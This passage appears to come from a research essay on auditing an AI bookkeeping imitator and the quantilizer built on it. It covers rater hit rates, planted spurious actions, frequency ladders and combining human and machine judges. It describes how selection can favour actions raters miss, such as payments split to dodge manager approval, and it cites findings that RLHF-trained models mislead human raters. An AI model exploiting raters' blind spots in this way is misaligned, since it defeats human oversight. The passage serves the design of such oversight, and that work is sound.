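Suppose that the second check is reliable and confirms none of the flags. This doesn't show that ε is zero, but it does limit how large ε is likely to be. A random proposal is spurious with probability ε, and raters flag a spurious proposal with probability h, their hit rate. Each proposal therefore has a probability of hε of producing a confirmed find. The probability that n independent proposals produce none is

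(1 − hε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−hnε).

The 95% upper limit is the value of ε at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Setting e^(−hnε) = 0.05 gives hnε = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit on ε ≈ 3/(hn).

With h = 0.7, an auditor who wants an upper limit on ε of 1 in 10,000 needs n = 3/(0.7 × 0.0001), or about 43,000 proposals. At 30 seconds each, the first reading would take about 360 hours. An imitator with an ε of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce three confirmed finds on average and would pass, with no confirmed finds, 5% of the time. An imitator ten times better would still fail 26% of the time. With one confirmed find, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/(hn), or 1.6 in 10,000.

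The limit is useful only if it is low enough for the selection step that follows. If spurious actions have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, they could make up 10% of the decisions of a quantilizer with f = 1 in 1,000. To keep that share below 1%, the auditor would need a limit of 1 in 100,000 and therefore about 430,000 proposals.

The next table shows what happens if raters with the same sensitivity become looser or stricter.

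| Raters' criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are correct, if ε is 1 in 10,000 | Proposals needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Approximate number of flags to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 91% | 20% | 0.05% | 33,000 | 6,600 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 0.14% | 43,000 | 2,100 |
| Strict | 18% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 168,000 | 170 |

Strict raters have to read about four times as many proposals as raters in the middle row, but they leave far fewer flags for the second check. A low hit rate is therefore acceptable if the auditor knows about it. If raters become strict without anyone noticing, the reported upper limit will be too low. For example, if the auditor assumes a hit rate of 70% and stops at 43,000 proposals, but the true rate has fallen to 18%, the real upper limit is about 3.9 in 10,000, nearly four times the reported one.

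### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the proposals are independent samples from the situations the imitator will face. That fails if an auditor takes 43 invoices and draws 1,000 proposals for each. Suppose that the imitator does something spurious 10% of the time on 1 invoice in 1,000, and never on the rest. Its average spurious mass is still 1 in 10,000. But there is a 96% chance that none of the 43 invoices is of the bad kind, so the imitator would pass about 96% of the time, when it should pass only 5% of the time. The auditor can avoid this by drawing each proposal for a different, randomly chosen invoice, though that doesn't help with kinds of invoice that have yet to appear, such as the first one in Icelandic krónur.

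The auditor also has to know h, the raters' hit rate. A hit rate measured in a practice session full of spurious examples will probably be too high. The radiologists, for example, found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory but 70% in the clinic. If raters performed like Airport Scanner players searching for the rarest items, h would be 0.27, and the auditor would need about 111,000 proposals instead of 43,000. The hit rate may also change during the audit. According to CREST, people slowly build up an expectation of how often targets appear, and long experience influences them more than recent trials do. A hit rate from a rater's first day may therefore be out of date a month later. Planting known spurious examples among the proposals would help the auditor track the hit rate, but only for actions like the planted ones.

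The second check can fail as well. If ε is 1 in 10,000, an audit of 43,000 proposals produces about 2,100 flags, of which only about three are spurious actions, so the people checking the flags are also looking for rare targets. If they recognise only 70% of those spurious actions, the combined hit rate is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the audit needs about 61,000 proposals. They may also mistake something that real bookkeepers rarely do for a spurious action. If they did so for only 1 false alarm in 1,000, the audit would produce about two false finds, and even a perfect imitator would usually fail.

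The most serious problem is that h may differ from one kind of action to another. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. When a display contained an easier and a harder target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% that random lapses would produce. Some targets are easier to miss than others, which an average hit rate doesn't show.

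Suppose the bookkeeping imitator has two kinds of spurious action. Some are garbled entries, which raters catch 90% of the time. Others are payments split to avoid a manager's approval, which raters catch 2% of the time. If three quarters of the auditor's test examples are garbled entries, the average hit rate will be 68%, close to the 70% in the earlier calculation. But a clean audit really limits a weighted sum:

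0.9 × ε(garbled) + 0.02 × ε(split) ≤ 3/n, approximately.

With 43,000 proposals, this puts the rate of garbled entries below about 0.8 in 10,000, but split payments could still make up as many as 35 in 10,000. If raters never caught split payments, h would be zero, and the audit would set no upper limit on their rate, however many proposals the raters read.

Selection then makes the problem worse. A garbled entry will usually score badly and drop out because it is unlikely to settle a dispute, but a split payment may score very well because it clears the invoice without waiting for a manager. At a rate of 35 in 10,000, split payments could fill the top thousandth from which the quantilizer draws, even though the audit of its base distribution found no problems.

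## How an audit could use human judges better

### Reading what the optimiser picks

An auditor can address the split payments directly by showing raters the quantilizer's selected actions instead of the imitator's raw proposals. If all the spurious actions score well, 1,000 selected actions will include about 100 of them. Raters with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 70 of those and 45 of the other 900, so 61% of their flags would be correct, compared with 0.14% in a random sample of raw proposals. The share is higher because the quantilizer concentrates the spurious actions, not because the raters have improved. This helps with the fifth premise, that raters see enough spurious actions.

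This also saves people a lot of time. The formula for a clean audit still applies, with the spurious share of selected actions in place of ε. To show that this share is below 1%, the auditor needs about 3/(0.7 × 0.01), or 430, selected actions with no confirmed finds. The imitator still has to generate about 430,000 proposals, because each selected action comes from the top thousandth of the proposals for its invoice. But people read only the 430 selected actions, which takes about 3.6 hours at 30 seconds each, compared with about 3,600 hours for all the proposals.

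However, a clean audit of selected actions covers only the score used to select them, whereas a limit on ε holds for any score the optimiser might use. A new score therefore needs a new audit. Harder selection on the same score doesn't, but the limit is weaker. If spurious actions make up at most 1% of the top thousandth, their total probability there is at most 1 in 100,000, so they can make up at most 10% of the top ten-thousandth.

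A more serious objection is that selection may favour spurious actions that look plausible. If all 100 spurious actions were split payments, which raters catch 2% of the time, raters would flag two of them along with 45 ordinary actions, so only 4% of flags would be correct. The danger is greatest when rater approval is part of the score, because optimisation then rewards whatever raters fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training language models to maximise predicted human approval made people 18–24 percentage points more likely to approve wrong answers.

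The auditor should therefore keep the ratings out of both the score and the training data. Even then, a developer who resubmits new versions until one passes is still selecting manually for rater approval. If every version should fail but each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51%. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports the failed attempts.

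### Comparing them with real actions

To interpret the flags, the auditor needs to know how often raters flag things that people really do. A sample of ordinary bookkeeping would make the raters look too accurate, because hardly anyone objects to a request for timesheets. The quantilizer tends to select unusual actions, so the real actions used for comparison should be unusual too. From a firm's records of 100,000 disputes, the auditor could take the 1,000 that bookkeepers cleared fastest, since the quantilizer's score also favours speed. A few of these will be odd but genuine, such as the phone call to the supplier's site manager.

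The auditor can then estimate the spurious share without deciding whether each flag is right:

spurious share ≈ (flag rate for selected actions − flag rate for real actions) / (hit rate − flag rate for real actions).

In the example, this is (11.5% − 5%) / (70% − 5%), or 10%. With 1,000 actions of each kind, sampling error in the two flag rates gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The comparison partly corrects for failures of the second premise, that plausibility judgements follow p. Raters who wrongly reject unusual human behaviour will do so in both groups, so that error cancels. The opposite error, accepting actions that nobody takes, does not cancel, because it lowers the hit rate.

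The comparison fails if raters can tell the two groups apart by something irrelevant, such as typing errors in the real bookkeepers' notes. Someone who doesn't know where each action came from should rewrite all the actions in one format. The rewrites must keep the context, such as the finance director's two telephone calls.

If an audit did without raters and treated any action missing from the records as spurious, most of the actions it rejected could be human ones. Suppose that 300 kinds of action occur exactly once in the 100,000 disputes. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, about 300 in 100,000 of bookkeepers' future actions, or 0.3%, will then be of kinds that the records don't contain. That is 30 times the imitator's spurious mass.

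### Planting known spurious actions

The auditor also needs the hit rate for the estimate, and can measure it by planting actions known to be spurious. Airports in many countries do something similar with Threat Image Projection systems, which insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tell screeners which threats were fictitious.

Planting targets may also counter the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays and gave feedback after each one. About half of the students saw these scattered among the original displays, and all 50 contained a T. The rest saw them in a single block, and half contained a T. Both methods raised the share of Ts that students found in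 the original displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the commonly planted target and did not examine more items overall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting absurd dates may therefore not help raters notice split payments.

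Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. Using the same amount of labour, the researchers had either two people search every image, or one person search each image with many planted targets mixed in. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, it increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity, because their participants raised so few false alarms. But an auditor can accept a looser criterion for flagging actions, since they can measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate using the planted and real actions.

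The auditor should give feedback on some planted actions, to keep raters alert, and use others without feedback to measure the hit rate. If raters catch 35 of 50 in the second group, the 95% interval for their hit rate runs from about 55% to 82%. Using the lower figure, the auditor would need about 545 selected actions instead of 430 to limit the spurious share to 1%. The auditor should measure the hit rate separately for each kind of planted action.

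Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did no better than chance on flaws that arose from ordinary training. Human raters could have the same weakness. Reusing spurious actions from earlier audits would make the test more realistic, though it would include only those that somebody had caught. Auditors could also plant operations that the imitator's connection to the accounting software permits but the staff's screens do not. Like illegal chess moves, these have a p of zero, though they may be unusually easy to recognise.

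### Choosing the least likely action

Asking judges a different question might reduce the low-prevalence effect without any planted targets. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, in which participants picked the item most similar to the target in every display, even when the target was absent. The researchers found no low-prevalence effect under these instructions, but a strong one under the usual instructions.

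The drawback is that people pick something even when there is nothing to find. Becker and colleagues describe a later study by Gillies and Kosovicheva that also asked whether the chosen item was really a target, and the low-prevalence effect returned in those answers.

An audit could avoid the second question by measuring how often raters choose the imitator's action. Each set would contain one selected action and four real ones that scored about as well, and raters would choose the one a bookkeeper was least likely to take. If the imitator did only what people do, raters would choose its action 20% of the time. If 10% of its selected actions were spurious and raters always recognised them, they would choose its action 28% of the time. Over 1,000 sets, that 8-point difference would be more than six standard errors.

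Raters have to choose every time, so they can't gradually become more reluctant to flag anything. But they have to read 5,000 actions, and the result doesn't identify which of their choices were spurious. The evidence for this method also comes from tasks in which people look at pictures, so it may not carry over to judging what people would do.

### Asking how many people would do it

The auditor could avoid the vague word "plausibly" by asking judges about frequency: "Of 10,000 bookkeepers with this invoice, how many would do this?" The auditor could then compare the median answer with q, the imitator's own probability for that kind of action. If 40 in a million proposals for the invoice changed the due date to 2126, q would be 0.4 in 10,000. An answer of zero in 10,000 could not show whether the imitator had overestimated p, so the auditor would need to ask about a larger number of bookkeepers.

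Asking judges for frequencies instead of percentages has some support. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* cites research suggesting that people express their beliefs more accurately as frequencies. But its own questions only allowed whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could enter a positive probability below 1%.

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. After seeing eight or ten events with known low probabilities, the same people gave a median answer of 1 in 30 million, about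 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the lowest reference events in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained.

Nobody knows the true answer to that question, so the survey doesn't show which estimate was better. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about whether the reference events or a switch from percentages to odds had caused the change. The switch may have contributed, since *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as higher when it was written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. Someone who wants to convey a tiny risk may therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds.

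Paying raters for accuracy may not solve the problem. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that a question's design can supply an uninformative default that influences people's answers even when they have good incentives. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. An audit asks raters to think about tiny probabilities, so they may accept spurious actions after imagining someone who might take them.

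Asking raters to place each proposed action on a list of real actions, ranked by frequency, might work better than asking them for a number. The auditor would know the frequencies from records. For example, 1 bookkeeper in 5,000 types the invoice number into the amount box. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger did not know whether such comparisons help on average.

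The ladder can stop at a frequency above zero. If real bookkeepers take an action 1 time in 100,000, a quantilizer with f = 1 in 1,000 based on their true behaviour would choose it at most 1% of the time. An auditor who accepts that rate can end the ladder there and group all rarer actions together. But a firm with 100,000 recorded disputes would have only about one example of an action on the lowest rung, so several firms would need to combine their records. The auditor should also give different raters ladders with different lowest rungs. If the answers always fall just below the lowest rung, wherever it is, the raters mean only "very rare", and the auditor shouldn't turn their answers into numbers.

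### Asking about harm separately

Taylor's guarantee limits expected cost, so an auditor also needs to know what the selected actions would cost. Proposing an arbitrator is spurious but harmless, while a person might well pay for all 40 hours, which would lose the firm money. Judgments of plausibility alone don't show this difference in cost, so the auditor could also ask judges how much the firm, the supplier or anyone else would lose if the action went ahead.

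Separate questions let raters record disapproval outside their estimate of p, but disapproval may still influence that estimate. Acierno and colleagues' participants also gave separate ratings, yet they tended to rate immoral actions as improbable. The auditor can check for this bias by testing whether raters underestimate the frequency of the harmful actions among the audit's real ones.

The auditor could also use the two answers to decide which actions to investigate. An action that is both rare and harmful should not go ahead without approval. An action that seems harmless but that no bookkeeper would take still deserves attention, because the optimiser chose it for some reason. For example, thirty small payments may look harmless, but the auditor should ask why one payment would not do.

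Harm ratings can supplement Taylor's bound but can't replace it, because average ratings cannot rule out rare disasters. If 1 selected action in 10,000 cost £50 million, such actions would add £5,000 to the expected cost of each decision, but a sample of 1,000 would have only a 9.5% chance of including one. The bound limits the expected cost of these actions even if nobody recognises them, provided that the base distribution's expected cost is low.

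### Adding experts and machine judges

Experienced bookkeepers know what the software allows and why people bend the rules. Machine judges can read every proposal without fatigue, and in the source judgements collected by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2, which was higher than people's. Combining human and machine judges helps most if they miss different implausible actions.

Suppose that an expert and a machine each miss 30% of spurious actions, and the auditor investigates anything that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 17%. If they always miss the same actions, adding the second judge won't catch any more of them.

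*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Together, the judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones, and on 5.1% of items all nine were wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. An auditor who uses ten machine judges should not treat a unanimous verdict as ten independent opinions.

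People and machines may differ more than people do from one another, but the gains from combining their judgments are uncertain. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

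*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain on a wider range of tasks. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items. People were right on another 8.9% that the model got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, and the study was too small to establish that this was an improvement. On tasks about detecting deception, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right. An auditor who sent raters only the cases where a machine was unsure could therefore miss many important cases.

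The results were more encouraging in one set of tasks about sabotage, where people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud and the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. These participants were not experts, and bookkeepers might contribute more. But a machine judge trained on much the same text as the imitator might make the same mistakes about what people do.

Raters should give their own answers before they see a machine's verdict. Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's judgement with its reasoning or confidence made them follow its mistakes. Showing only search results and selected evidence improved their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% on the sentences where the AI was unsure. This benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than working alone. In the bookkeeping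 audit, the machine could find the supplier's earlier invoices and leave the rater to interpret them.

To check whether the experts' and the machine's errors are independent, the auditor can count how many of the planted actions that the experts missed were caught by the machine. If the experts catch 70% of 200 planted actions, they miss about 60. If the machine catches 70% of all planted actions but only 30% of those 60, the auditor should use the measured joint hit rate instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

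### A protocol for the bookkeeping imitator

1. Fix the imitator, the score and f. Draw 1,000 disputed invoices at random, generate 1,000 proposals for each, and take one action that the quantilizer selects from each set.
2. Add 1,000 real actions that scored well and 200 planted spurious ones of at least four kinds. Describe them all in the same format, with the same amount of context, and shuffle them.
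3. Have three bookkeepers from different firms judge each action independently. They place it on the frequency ladder and then estimate the harm, and they can go back and change their answers. Give feedback on half of the planted actions only.
4. Have a machine judge assess the same actions separately. Send anything that a bookkeeper or the machine flags to a reviewer, who does not know where it came from and can consult other firms' records.
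5. Report the flag rates for selected, real and planted actions, the hit rate for each kind of planted action, and every earlier audit that the imitator failed. Repeat the audit whenever the imitator, the score or f changes.

At two minutes per action, the bookkeepers' part would take about 220 hours. That is less than the 360 hours for the earlier audit of 43,000 raw proposals at 30 seconds each, even though the bookkeepers would have four times as long for each action.

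Before relying on this protocol, the auditor would need to know whether raters catch the spurious actions that imitators actually produce. Researchers could test this by pooling 10 million disputes from many firms, training an imitator on 100,000 of them and keeping the rest hidden. Raters would judge 2,000 selected actions, and the researchers would then look for each one in the hidden records. If an action never occurs in 9.9 million comparable disputes, its p is very probably below 3 in 10 million. If only 30,000 disputes are comparable, the limit rises to 1 in 10,000, so the experiment might have to start with chess or online shopping, where more records exist.

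If 10% of the selected actions proved spurious, the researchers could measure the hit rate on about 200 spurious actions, enough to estimate a rate near 70% to within about six percentage points. They could then compare this rate with the hit rate for planted actions. They could also assign raters at random to the ladder or the plain question about plausibility, and repeat the test with an optimiser that includes rater approval in its score.

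Finally, they could remove every invoice in Icelandic krónur from the training data but leave those invoices in the hidden records. This would show how well raters catch the imitator's mistakes in a situation that is new to it but familiar to bookkeepers who have handled such invoices.
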